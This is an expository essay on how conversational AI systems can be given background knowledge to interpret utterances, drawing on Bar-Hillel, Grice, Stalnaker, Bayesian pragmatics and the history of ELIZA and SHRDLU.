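# Giving a conversational AI a built-in background for interpreting what people say

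## What does it mean to give a conversational system a background?

A conversational AI system is a computer program that people talk to by voice or typing. To answer sensibly, it has to work out what they mean, which is often unclear from the words alone. Human listeners use what they already know about how the world works, where and when the conversation is happening, and who is speaking. Researchers have tried to give programs a substitute for that knowledge. Some built a small simulated world for the program to talk about. Others gave the program a role to play, facts to read before the conversation starts, or a restricted selection of training text.

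A classic statement of the difficulty comes from machine translation. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) argued that computers would not match human translators in the foreseeable future. He based much of his argument on the sentence "The box was in the pen." In the surrounding story, a boy called Little John has been looking for his toy box and is very happy to find it. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. English speakers understand it here as the enclosure, usually without noticing the other meaning.

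Grammar does not help a program make the same choice, because "pen" is a noun in both senses and the sentence has the same structure either way. A dictionary lists both meanings but does not show which one applies. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped to start research on machine translation, had suggested that enough words on either side of an ambiguous word would fix its meaning. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true for intelligent readers, but that Weaver had assumed without argument that it was also true for machines. In his example, a program that treats "inkstand" as a sign of the writing tool will interpret "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly and "The inkstand was in the pen" incorrectly. The two sentences contain the same words but differ in which object has to fit inside the other, and judging that requires knowing roughly how big the objects are.

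So the missing ingredient is a fact about sizes. *Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007), a later study of how programs can choose between the senses of a word, spells it out as two rather odd pieces of information: toy boxes are smaller than playpens, and toy boxes are larger than writing pens. The program would also need some way of drawing the conclusion from them. (Even then the answer is only very probable. Bar-Hillel allowed that the passage might belong to a fairy tale or a dream, where boxes can fit into anything.)

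An *utterance* is something that someone in a conversation says or types. Its *interpretation* is the meaning a listener settles on, out of those the words allow. The listener's *background* is the knowledge, beliefs and situation that the listener brings to the utterance. A program may get its background from learning, from facts that somebody wrote in, or from a simulation. A *persona* is a person or role that someone tells or trains a system to speak as, such as a ship's doctor or a patient tutor. An *environment* is the real or simulated surroundings of the conversation, including the objects and people in them. The persona contributes to the background by establishing who is listening, and the environment by establishing what is going on around the listener.

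### Supplying context and ruling things out

In the example of Little John's box, a single fact about sizes both supplies something the words left out and rules out the writing pen. These two functions are separate in other cases, but they are hard to tell apart here because ruling out one of two meanings leaves the other.

The philosophers Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, use the example "I am here now". Said by Sterken at noon on 12 February 2025, it means that she is in Hong Kong then. Said by Kirkpatrick at eight in the evening, it means that he is in Oxford then. To interpret the sentence, a listener needs to know who is speaking, where and when, rather than which dictionary meaning of a word is intended. A program that has only the text lacks that information, and general knowledge does not supply it. Sterken and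 Kirkpatrick also imagine a user who asks for advice about a "work conflict" without naming an industry. A system may know a great deal about offices, universities and gig work and still give advice that mixes up the three, because nobody told it which one the user works in.

Too much knowledge can also make a statement hard to interpret. Suppose a system is playing a clerk at an observatory in 1890, and someone types, "Our computer died this morning." Observatories of that period employed people, called computers, to do calculations by hand. A program without that fact needs somebody to supply it. But a program trained on a vast amount of text about laptops must also disregard the modern meaning of "computer." Supplying the fact about observatories does not by itself accomplish that, because the modern meaning is still available and far more familiar.

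Exclusion covers things a character has had no chance to find out, as well as the meanings of words. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) looks at characters in games and simulations, where the system records what each character can see, hear and understand. If two characters whisper in a corner, a third across the room should not act on what they said, even though the program that produces the third character's lines may have access to the whole scene.

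A background narrow enough to exclude the wrong reading in most cases can exclude the right one in a few. Bar-Hillel saw this risk in the special glossaries that translators proposed for particular fields. In a chemistry paper, a given Russian word will nearly always have one English equivalent, so a chemistry glossary keeps that one and drops the others. This works well, but he worried that on the rare occasion when the word means something else, the program would produce a sentence that makes sense but is wrong, and the human editor checking the output would have no reason to question it.

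In 1960 the lack of knowledge was by far the bigger worry. Bar-Hillel's colleagues asked him why one could not just give the machine the facts it lacked. He replied that this would mean equipping it with a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical" because people know, in a sense, infinitely many things. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine, or ten, or eleven, without having stored any of this separately. A machine would need to draw such inferences when a person would, and he knew of no serious proposal for making it do this.

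Because writing in so much knowledge by hand is impractical, the 2007 study of word senses proposes learning it from large amounts of ordinary text instead. Present-day language models do this on an enormous scale, and they bring to a conversation a good part of the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel thought impossible. The worry now is too much knowledge rather than too little, since theirs includes facts that an observatory clerk in 1890 should not have.

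### What the speaker meant and what a listener would make of it

People may want to give a system a background so that it recovers what the speaker meant, or so that it reacts as a particular kind of listener would, whatever the speaker meant. These two goals are easy to confuse.

In the clerk example, the two aims can require different replies. Suppose a visitor to a museum website types "Our computer died this morning," meaning the family laptop. A system that aims to recover the speaker's meaning should understand that a machine has stopped working. A system that aims to react as the clerk should understand that a colleague has died and offer condolences. If the visitor is instead playing along and means an employee of the observatory, both aims lead to the same reply, which is probably why people confuse them.

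Translation is a matter of recovering meaning. Bar-Hillel's program was supposed to find the meaning that any competent reader would find, and it did not have to stay within the limits of what a character knows. A game character mostly has to react as that character would. The same is true of a simulated patient who reads a draft leaflet so that a hospital can guess what real patients will misunderstand. Checking whether a system recovered a meaning requires knowing what the speaker intended, whereas checking whether it reacted as a patient would requires knowing how patients react, including the mistakes they make. In the patient's case, an interpretation better informed than the patients' own would count against the system.

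A background can also describe the other party in the conversation. Sterken and Kirkpatrick give the example of a user who tells a model to act as a historian of eighteenth-century trade routes and explain the Silk Road to a high-school student. The historian is the model's persona and the student is its audience. The model is supposed to write for the student without losing the historian's knowledge.

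### How developers make and use a language model

Most conversational systems are now built on a large language model, a program that has learned to continue text by training on large amounts of it. Developers first collect and clean this text. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, they show the model the beginning of a document (a news article, a piece of code, an argument on a web forum) and have it predict what comes next in units called tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model is a large network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them are numbers called *weights*. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to improve similar predictions in future. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months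 on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model's knowledge is stored in the weights as a result of this training, and was not written in by anyone as a list of facts.

Predicting text well takes knowledge of what the text is about, and often of the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written for the AI company Anthropic, includes a short story completed by a model that had been through pre-training only. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue such a story plausibly, a model has to keep Linda's beliefs separate from David's, and both separate from what the author knows. For this reason, the researchers compare a language model to an author who can produce many characters.

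After pre-training, developers use post-training to turn the general predictor into an assistant. They give the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the weights further, so that helpful and accurate replies become more likely and harmful ones less likely. According to Marks and colleagues, the assistant is still something like a character, which post-training has selected and refined from the many the model could already produce, though they are unsure how complete this account is. Even if it is incomplete, the distinction between character and program is useful, because the character can lack knowledge that the weights contain.

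When someone uses the finished model, it receives an *input*: a stretch of text that normally holds the whole conversation so far, together with anything the developer or user has put in front of it. The model calculates how likely each possible next token is, a token is chosen, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. In symbols, it computes

P(next token | input; weights).

Talking to the model changes its input but not its weights. A mechanism called attention weighs how much each token in the input bears on the others, however far apart they are, so a line near the top about an observatory in 1890 can change how the model processes the word "computer" many pages later. The input can't be longer than the context window, so a conversation that outgrows it loses some of its text. Sterken and Kirkpatrick describe the usual case, in which the oldest text drops out and the model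 can no longer tell whom "he" refers to.

A company that offers a model to the public usually begins the input with a *system prompt*, a text that sets the model's role and situation before the user types anything. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), for example, runs several pages. It names the products the model may need to discuss and describes the tone it should take. The model's reliable knowledge ends in May 2026, and the prompt instructs it to answer as a very well-informed person from that month would when talking to someone from the current date, which software fills in. The prompt also reports that the company suspended access to two of its models in June 2026 and restored it on 1 July. It notes that this notice is the model's only source for these events, since they happened after the training text ends.

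### Where the background can go

A developer can put a system's background in three places. The first is a *world state*, a record of what is currently true in a real or simulated environment, kept by software outside the language model. For the observatory, this might be a table that shows who is in which room, who is on duty tonight and which letters the clerk has opened. The software updates the table as things happen and can look up exact answers in it. Some early programs, such as SHRDLU with its simulated tabletop of toy blocks, worked from such a record and had no language model.

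The second place to put a background is the model's input. The developer or the user writes it as text, such as a description of the clerk, some facts about observatories, or a few sample conversations. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 experiment in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's request, to get a model to behave like one. A background in the input is easy to write and to change between conversations. But it only adds information, so telling the model to be a clerk in 1890 removes nothing about laptops from its weights.

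The third place to put a background is in the model's weights. A developer can train an existing model further on the letters and conversations of observatory clerks, or train a new one on chosen text, for instance by leaving out everything written after 1890. Both options take much more work, and a single fact is harder to find or correct in the weights than in a table. But training a new model can keep later meanings out entirely. If the training text never mentions electronic computers, the model has no such meaning of "computer" to suppress.

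Researchers who study the memory of language models make similar distinctions. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) distinguishes what is in the weights, what is in the context window and what is in external storage. *Rethinking Memory in LLM based Agents* (2025) separates only the weights from explicit information outside them, which it divides into unstructured material, such as text and images, and structured records, such as tables. These distinctions are less firm in practice. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a document fetched from external storage has to go into the prompt, and so become part of the input, before the model can use it. The same is true of a world state that a developer connects to a language model. The table may correctly record that the clerk has not opened a certain letter, but the model has access only to the rows and letters that the software copies into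 the input.

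## How does background knowledge settle what an utterance means?

Understanding Bar-Hillel's toy box example takes one fact about sizes. Listeners need more than that in most conversations, because people often mean things that go beyond the dictionary meanings of their words. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of how listeners work out these meanings.

In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) separates what a speaker says from what the speaker *implicates*, his term for meaning something without saying it. In his first example, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and the speaker answers that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. In the remark about prison, the speaker says only that the man hasn't been there, but he may implicate that the man is likely to give in to temptation or that his colleagues are treacherous.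 Which of these he implicates depends on what the two of them know about the man and the bank.

A listener needs some background even to work out what someone said, for the same reasons as with "pen" and "I am here now". In Grice's example, "He is in the grip of a vice", the listener has to know who "he" is and whether the vice is a bad trait or a tool.

Grice explains the implicated part by proposing that people in a conversation expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires at that point. He calls this the Cooperative Principle. Davies (2000) thinks writers on language tend to confuse this technical sense of "cooperative" with the everyday one. Under the principle are maxims that speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs and no more, avoid saying what they believe false or have no evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. A listener can work out what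 a speaker implicates by assuming that the speaker is following these maxims. For example, a driver beside a stranded car says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought that the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so that is what he implicates.

An incomplete answer can be informative too. Two people are planning a holiday in France, and one asks where a friend lives, hoping to visit him. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France," knowing that this is less than the first person needs. The most likely explanation is that the second person doesn't know which town, and would rather be vague than name one without evidence.

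According to Grice, a listener works out an implicature from the meanings and references of the words, the maxims, the context and other background knowledge. The listener also relies on both parties having all of this available and knowing or assuming that they do. Without this, the inference about the petrol fails. A passer-by who thought of a garage as a place to park would have implicated nothing about petrol, however much the driver knew about garages.

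### What speaker and listener take for granted

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker made Grice's last item a subject in its own right. *Common ground* is what the parties to a conversation take each other to know and accept. In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) builds this idea from common belief. Something is common belief in a group if everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. In the simplest case, a speaker presupposes whatever she believes to be common belief. Two people can then presuppose different things only if at least one of them is mistaken about what is common belief.

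People sometimes go along with things they do not believe, out of politeness, for convenience or for the sake of argument. Stalnaker's final definition of common ground therefore starts from acceptance rather than belief. A proposition is common ground if everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on.

Common ground changes as people talk. On Stalnaker's picture, as Sterken and Kirkpatrick describe it, an assertion is a proposal to add something to the common ground. Information can also be added without being asserted. Suppose Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob didn't know that she had a sister, but he assumes that she would know, so he accepts it and the conversation continues. This is called *accommodation*, and it means that not all of the background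 for an utterance has to be in place beforehand.

Two of Stalnaker's other examples show why a listener's private knowledge, even if accurate, is not enough to understand a speaker. In one, Alice sees Bob holding his baby daughter and asks, "How old is he?" Bob understands the question because he can see that Alice has taken the baby for a boy. In the other, Alice remarks at a cocktail party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher, and Bob knows that the man she has in mind is drinking Perrier. If the example also included a guest who really was drinking a martini, Bob's better knowledge of the drinks would lead him to the wrong man unless he also estimated what Alice believes. He may even have to estimate what she thinks he believes, since she may know that the drink is Perrier and say "martini" because she expects the glass to fool him.

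Sometimes a listener can tell that he doesn't know what the speaker is taking for granted. Alice points vaguely at a group and says, "She is the senior senator from California." Bob realises that Alice thinks it is obvious which woman she means, but he doesn't know which one, and goodwill won't help him work it out. Other mismatches go unnoticed. Sterken and Kirkpatrick imagine John, who thinks that Jones murdered Smith, and Mary, who thinks that Brown did. As they discuss "the murderer of Smith", John revises his opinion of Jones and Mary revises hers of Brown.

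### How people check that they have understood

John and Mary could go on like this for some time, but ordinary conversation gives people many chances to catch a mismatch. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use *grounding* to mean the process by which people establish that they have understood each other. In one of their recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, but stumbles over the last word. She repeats "have a car?", he says yes, and then she answers that they don't. Clark and Brennan argue that Alan had not succeeded in asking his question until that point, even though he had uttered all of it.

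On their account, a contribution to a conversation has a presentation phase, in which one person offers an utterance, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. The evidence only has to be good enough for current purposes, so chatting casually requires less of it than taking down a reference number. People look for positive signs of understanding, such as an "uh huh", continued attention, or a next remark that makes sense as a reply, rather than assuming that silence means success.

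The reply is particularly useful because it can reveal which interpretation the listener chose. Clark and Brennan borrow an exchange from the comedian Chico Marx, in which a woman asks where she can get hold of him and he warns her that he is very ticklish. She now knows that he took "get hold of" literally and can ask where he lives instead. People rely on this so heavily that they often offer a rough utterance and let the listener help, which usually takes the two of them less effort in total than planning a perfect one. Language models commonly answer fluently without checking their interpretation, which deprives users of some of that help.

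### Weighing one meaning against another

None of this gives a listener a way to decide between two interpretations that both have something in their favour. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games*, turned part of Grice's account into a calculation, now known as the *rational speech act model*. It uses Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Applied to interpretation in general, the rule is:

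P(meaning | words, background) ∝ P(words | meaning, background) × P(meaning | background)

The upright bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the *prior*, the probability of a meaning before the listener hears the words. The term before it is the *likelihood*, the probability that a speaker who intends that meaning would choose those words. The listener multiplies the two for every candidate meaning, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to 1.

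Frank and Goodman's candidates were objects on a screen. If the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker says "blue", the word fits two of them equally well. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one. In the model, a speaker chooses among the words that are true of an object in proportion to 1 divided by the number of objects each word fits. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" each fit two objects, so the speaker says "blue" half the time. For the blue circle, the probability of "blue" is 1/2 divided by (1/2 + 1), or one third. If the objects had equal priors, the listener should favour the blue square over the blue circle by 60% to 40%.

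To test the model, Frank and Goodman asked 745 people in the United States one question each online. One group bet on which word they would use for an object. A second group were told that a speaker had used an unknown word and bet on which object it referred to. These bets supplied the model's priors, which Frank and Goodman measured because they knew of no way to calculate in advance how much an object would stand out. A third group were given a real word and bet on the object. The model's predictions correlated almost perfectly with this group's bets (r = 0.99). The correlation was 0.87 without the cases in which the model gave an object a probability of zero or one.

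### The groundskeeper and the pitch

The same arithmetic applies when a background favours the wrong meaning, as in this example with invented numbers. A groundskeeper at a sports club hears someone say, "The pitch was terrible." "Pitch" could mean the playing surface, a sales talk or the height of a musical note. Given his job, he starts with a prior of 0.90 for the playing surface and 0.05 for each of the others. A speaker could fairly naturally say this about any of the three, so the likelihoods are close. The speaker then adds, "You could see it on the clients' faces." Someone is much more likely to say that about a sales talk than about grass or a musical note.

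| Meaning of "pitch" | Prior | Likelihood of first sentence | Probability after first sentence | Likelihood of second sentence | Probability after second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing surface | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.885 | 0.01 | 0.210 |
| Sales talk | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.066 | 0.5 | 0.778 |
| Musical note | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.049 | 0.01 | 0.012 |

For the first sentence, the products are 0.27, 0.02 and 0.015, which add up to 0.305. The probability of the grass meaning is therefore 0.27/0.305, or about 0.89, so the groundskeeper thinks of grass, as most people would expect. The second sentence multiplies the odds of a sales talk against each of the other meanings by 50, which raises the probability of a sales talk to about 0.78. He strongly favored the wrong meaning at first and needed one more remark to correct it.

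Now suppose that whoever supplied his background had decided that groundskeepers don't discuss sales talks, and set the prior for that meaning to zero. After the first sentence he is about 95% sure that the playing surface is meant. The remark about the clients fits both remaining meanings equally badly, so he is still about 95% sure. More remarks about clients, slides and contracts would not help, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. If he had instead given the sales talk one chance in a thousand, taken from the playing surface's share, the second sentence would have raised it to only about 6%, but another clue of the same strength would have raised it to about 77%.

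The problem with Bar-Hillel's chemistry glossary is that it omits a word's unusual translation instead of marking it as unlikely. A listener who starts with the wrong meaning can recover if the background treats the right one as unlikely, but not if it excludes it. Excluding meanings is still right for a system playing an observatory clerk in 1890, who should never conclude that "our computer" means a laptop, however many hints the visitor gives.

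The groundskeeper's prior of 0.90 also came from his own working life, which makes it risky to rely on at a cocktail party. If he recognises the voice as the sales director's, he should ask what *she* is likely to be talking about. If he then changes the priors to 0.30 for the playing surface, 0.65 for a sales talk and 0.05 for a note, the first sentence alone makes a sales talk about 71% likely, although he has learned only who is speaking. She also knows that she is talking to a groundskeeper, so she had good reason to say "sales pitch" if she meant a sales talk. Her not saying it slightly favours the playing-surface reading and would lower the likelihood of 0.4. What each of them assumes about the other therefore affects both terms on the right of the formula.

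### Where the priors might come from

Frank and Goodman measured their priors by asking several hundred people about coloured shapes. A conversational system can't run a survey before every remark, so it needs another way to produce priors. Worden (2025) proposes one in *A Unified Theory of Language*, representing the common ground as a collection of facts. Each fact has a probability of being true and a *prominence*, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how likely the parties are to use it in interpreting what comes next.

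Things that both people can see have a prominence near 1. A fact they would have to infer has less, and its prominence falls with each further step of inference. Worden suggests at least halving it each time, but leaves the exact rule open. The listener tries facts in order of prominence and stops at the first one that fits. This partly answers Bar-Hillel's worry about the eight chairs, because although the parties could in principle infer endlessly many facts from what they know, they never have to go through them all. Prominence can also rise for a whole group of facts at once, so mentioning a restaurant makes waiters, menus and main courses more prominent.

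In Worden's worked example, Joe, Anna and Fred are all in view, with prominences of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and the speaker wants to pick out Fred. She first works out how a listener would interpret each word she might use. "He" would match Joe, so she rejects it. "Fred" conflicts with what she knows of Joe and Anna and matches only Fred, so she says that. The listener matches the word against the same facts in the same order by *unification*, which merges two descriptions if they are consistent and fails if they conflict. Both then raise Fred's prominence to 1.0 and lower the others', so from then on "he" will pick out Fred.

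Worden argues that because the two procedures mirror each other, the listener is certain to recover the speaker's meaning as long as both start with the same common ground and the same store of words. This argument doesn't cover Stalnaker's examples, where the difficulty is that Alice and Bob start with different beliefs about the baby or the drink. In *AI and World Models* (2026), Worden allows that two people's versions of the common ground may not match entirely, and relies on the two people to repair the conversation when it goes wrong. There is also little evidence that the mechanism works on a computer. The online demonstration he describes handles 40 English words in declarative sentences and leaves out the conversational part of the theory.

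### Objections to the Bayesian account

Frank and Goodman's near-perfect correlation may be weaker evidence than it seems that listeners reason about the speaker's choice of word. In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) compared the model with a much simpler "literal listener" model, which discards the objects that a word doesn't fit and divides the bets among the rest according to the priors, without accounting for what else the speaker could have said. Over three experiments, the full model predicted people's answers no better than the simpler one. Sikos and colleagues also point out that reasoning about the speaker's choice of word could have singled out the intended object in only about 17% of the original trials.

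An earlier replication used only trials of that kind. Its objects were a green circle, a green square and a blue circle, and reasoning about the speaker favours the green circle for both "green" and "circle". Only 12% of people chose the green circle before hearing a real word. Of those who heard "green", 64% chose it, which suggests that they were thinking about the speaker's alternatives. Of those who heard "circle", 35% chose it, and the rest chose the blue circle, which most people had chosen before hearing a real word.

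The objection is good, but it concerns the likelihood. The literal listener depends on priors at least as heavily as the full model does, so the result doesn't reduce the role of background knowledge. Strangers answering one question about coloured shapes also have little reason to think hard about the speaker, and they may think harder when they know the person.

Another objection is that the model gives background too much influence. People usually take "Mary came", in answer to a question about who came, to mean that only Mary did. But if everyone knows that Mary and John nearly always arrive together, a speaker could report both arrivals by mentioning Mary alone, and would have to say "only Mary" if John had stayed at home. Some versions of the model therefore predict that listeners will take "Mary came" to mean that John came too. Cremers, Wilcox and Spector (2022), in *Exhaustivity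 and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework*, tested for this effect and found no sign of it in people, though prior beliefs did affect which message speakers chose. The versions that best matched their data had a separate built-in mechanism for the "only" meaning. This mechanism is compatible with the Bayesian framework, but some of what people understand seems not to depend on their expectations about the world.

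The basic model also has trouble with meaning that comes from how a speaker phrases something. Grice contrasts saying that Miss X sang "Home Sweet Home" with saying that she produced a series of sounds corresponding closely to its score. The second suggests that the singing was awful. If both descriptions are true of exactly the same performances, the basic calculation gives no reason to connect the longer one with the bad ones. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2015), in *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference*, discuss this type of case and a harder one, which they trace to limits in how such models are built. In their remedy, the listener infers what the words mean as part of the same calculation, instead of starting with fixed meanings.

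Finally, the calculation needs a list of candidate meanings, and many remarks have no ready-made list. Grice accepted that the possible explanations of an implicature may be open-ended, and that what the speaker meant is then equally indefinite. Nobody could write down everything that the joke about the bank and the prison might suggest. A listener can instead use broad candidates ("something about his honesty") and reserve a little probability for a meaning that is not on the list. The groundskeeper whose background left out sales talks could have done this. The remark about the clients was a poor fit for every meaning he had thought of, so he could have begun to doubt his list and asked what sort of pitch she meant.

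## What did the first programs with a built-in context understand?

When none of the meanings he has thought of fits, the groundskeeper can ask what sort of pitch the speaker had in mind. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s, asked questions almost constantly, but it had no candidate meanings to choose between. Its best-known version played a psychotherapist, a role that hid the program's lack of knowledge because a therapist can keep a conversation going while appearing to know very little. A few years later, also at MIT, Terry Winograd limited the world of his program SHRDLU to a table, a box and some toy blocks, which was simple enough that he could give the program a complete description of it.

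### How ELIZA turned a remark into a reply

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explains his method by imagining a foreigner who knows little English but has a good ear. The foreigner hears "I am very unhappy these days," recognises only "I am," and wants to seem sympathetic. He can repeat the rest without understanding it and reply, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?"

The program does something similar using a *script*, which is a list of keywords with rules for each. It looks for keywords in what the user typed. If it finds several, it uses the one the script's author ranked highest. "I know everybody laughed at me," for example, contains the keywords "I" and "everybody". People who say "everybody" are often thinking of someone in particular, so Weizenbaum suggests giving that word the higher rank. The program can then reply, "Who in particular are you thinking of?"

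Next, the program tries the keyword's *decomposition rules*, which are templates for cutting a sentence into pieces. One of Weizenbaum's examples is:

(0 YOU 0 ME)

Each 0 stands for any number of words, so this template cuts "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A *reassembly rule* then builds a reply from some of the pieces:

(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

The 3 stands for the third piece, so the program types "What makes you think I hate you?" It would do the same with any other verb, including one the user had just made up.

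If a template doesn't fit the sentence, the program tries the next one. Each template has several reassembly rules, which the program uses in turn to avoid repeating itself. When it finds no keyword, it types something like "Please go on" or brings back a remark it stored earlier. A stored remark produced the most impressive moment in Weizenbaum's sample conversation. The user, who has been talking about a frightened father, types only "Bullies," and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that the user's boyfriend made them come here. ELIZA has no rule for "bullies", so it prints the earlier complaint about the boyfriend with the pronouns changed and a stock phrase in front. This makes it look as if the program has noticed a connection between the two men.

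DOCTOR, the psychotherapist script, has a rule that applies to the remark at the observatory. It gives the keyword "computer" a rank of 50, far above most others, and a template that matches any sentence. The first reply listed is "Do computers worry you?" A visitor who typed "Our computer died this morning" could therefore have received that reply whether a laptop or a colleague had died. The reply is passable for the laptop and bizarre for the colleague, but the program has not chosen between the two meanings in either case.

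### Why Weizenbaum chose a psychiatrist

Weizenbaum picked the psychiatric interview because it is one of the few kinds of conversation in which one party can pose as knowing almost nothing about the real world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes the question has a purpose, as Grice's account of conversation would predict, rather than concluding that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum points out that a program playing this role doesn't need to store any explicit information about the world.

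The user supplied much of ELIZA's background. Weizenbaum's follow-up paper, *Contextual understanding by computers* (1967), describes the instructions for a first session with DOCTOR. The user had to imagine having a problem that people discuss with psychiatrists, pretend to be talking to one, and never step out of that role. Even when users did this, the replies were not always good, and they got worse very quickly when someone stepped out of the role.

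People were generous toward the program while they stayed in the role of patient. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for a long time and knew it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and then asked him to leave the room. He took this as a sign of how well the program maintained an illusion of understanding. It also made the method's drawback clear to him, because DOCTOR kept conversations going by concealing its misunderstandings. People sometimes do that, for instance to be polite, but he didn't think a program should do it all the time.

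### "Maybe" and "tone"

Weizenbaum's 1967 paper is mostly about context. He calls the overall setting of a conversation, such as a psychiatric interview, its *global context*, and argues that nobody can understand anything without one. Strangers who meet first have to find one. Within the global context, people set up *subcontexts* as they move from topic to topic, and more subcontexts within those, so the conversation is shaped like a tree. Guests at a cocktail party pass from one subject to the next and rarely go back. Two physicists puzzling over an experiment keep returning to earlier questions, and may know they have finished when they return to the topic they started with.

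The original ELIZA had a global context but almost no subcontexts. Weizenbaum says that, apart from the line about the boyfriend, any continuity a reader sees in his sample conversation is an illusion, because every other reply depended only on what the user had just typed. The script also treated "maybe" the same way everywhere, with replies such as "You don't seem quite certain."

A later version of DOCTOR could do better because a rule that matched a sentence could open a subcontext, and other rules could check which subcontext was open before choosing a reply. In Weizenbaum's example, the user gives a reason beginning with "because" and ELIZA asks whether that is the real reason. The user types "Maybe," and ELIZA asks for a better reason, treating "maybe" as no. Soon after, the user complains of a headache and ELIZA suggests a psychological cause. The user types "Maybe" again, but this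 time ELIZA asks whether coming here might relieve the pain, treating "maybe" as yes. Both interpretations are sensible, but Weizenbaum had made them when he wrote the rules, and the program only had to detect which situation it was in.

He wanted to extend the idea from single replies to whole fields of knowledge. A new version of ELIZA could hold three scripts in memory at once and fetch others from a disk. In a hospital, one script might play an interviewer who knows just enough medicine to decide which specialist a patient should see, then hand the conversation to that specialist's script. The word "tone" would probably mean muscle tone in an internist's script and the tone of a sound in an ear specialist's. This is like the chemistry glossary that worried Bar-Hillel, but with a procedure for choosing the right glossary. An ear patient who meant muscle tone could still be misunderstood,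 though the specialist's script could pass the conversation back to the interviewer with an explanation.

Weizenbaum did not expect any of this to produce complete understanding. Each person brings to a conversation what the social psychologist Robert Abelson called a *belief structure*, which may be quite logical about the person's job and full of contradictions on more emotional subjects. It comes from a lifetime of experience, so nobody can fully share another person's. Weizenbaum concluded that people understand each other only to within acceptable tolerances, which depend on the purpose of the conversation. He thought machines should have to meet this same standard and no stricter one. Clark and Brennan later made a similar point about the evidence of understanding that people look for.

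### From concealing misunderstanding to revealing it

DOCTOR did well by that standard, since its purpose was to keep people talking. A program that has to give correct answers can't rely on "Please go on." Weizenbaum therefore wrote a script for the new ELIZA with the opposite aim of revealing what the program had not understood.

In the sample conversation, the user types in formulas for the area of a circle, a sphere and a square, and adds that the diameter of an object is twice its radius. The user then says that the radius of a ball is 10 and asks for its area. The user hasn't said what a ball is, so the program asks whether it should assume that the ball is a circle, and the user says no. It then asks whether the ball is a sphere and an object, the user says yes, and it answers 1256.6359. When the user asks for the ball's diameter, the program replies 20 without asking again, because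 it has stored the user's answer about the ball. Later the user mentions a globe and immediately explains that a globe is a sphere and a sphere is an object, so the program doesn't need to ask.

The same script also rejected small errors. The user taught it a few German phrases, including "wieviel ist" for "what is", and then asked in German for the square of x but typed "is" instead of "ist". The program replied that it didn't understand, then gave the answer once the user corrected the word. DOCTOR would have responded to almost any sentence with something other than an error message, misspelled or not.

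In another script, which Edwin Taylor of MIT wrote for teaching, a student has to work out how to synchronise a clock in New York with one in San Francisco. At one point the program types out an interpretation of the student's plan, that two signals will meet at or leave from a point halfway between the cities, and asks whether this is correct. Taylor wrote this line in advance, but it lets the student correct the program before it continues.

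Few people remember this side of ELIZA because its reputation comes mostly from DOCTOR, a script designed to conceal what the program didn't understand. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Bernie Cosell wrote a copy in the programming language Lisp almost as soon as the 1966 paper came out, using the method and the DOCTOR script in it. His copy spread quickly over the ARPAnet, a forerunner of the internet, where Weizenbaum's own program wasn't available. The original code was missing until 2021, when Jeff Shrager and the archivist Myles Crowley found it among Weizenbaum's papers at MIT, according to *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025). Software Heritage's online exhibition *ELIZA* lists other scripts, which discussed a poem and the states of New England, but says only DOCTOR was published.

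### SHRDLU's small world

Winograd thought ELIZA impressed people because Weizenbaum had severely restricted the kind of understanding it attempted. Its DOCTOR script would respond on any subject, but only in one shallow way, whereas SHRDLU attempted many kinds of understanding of a single subject.

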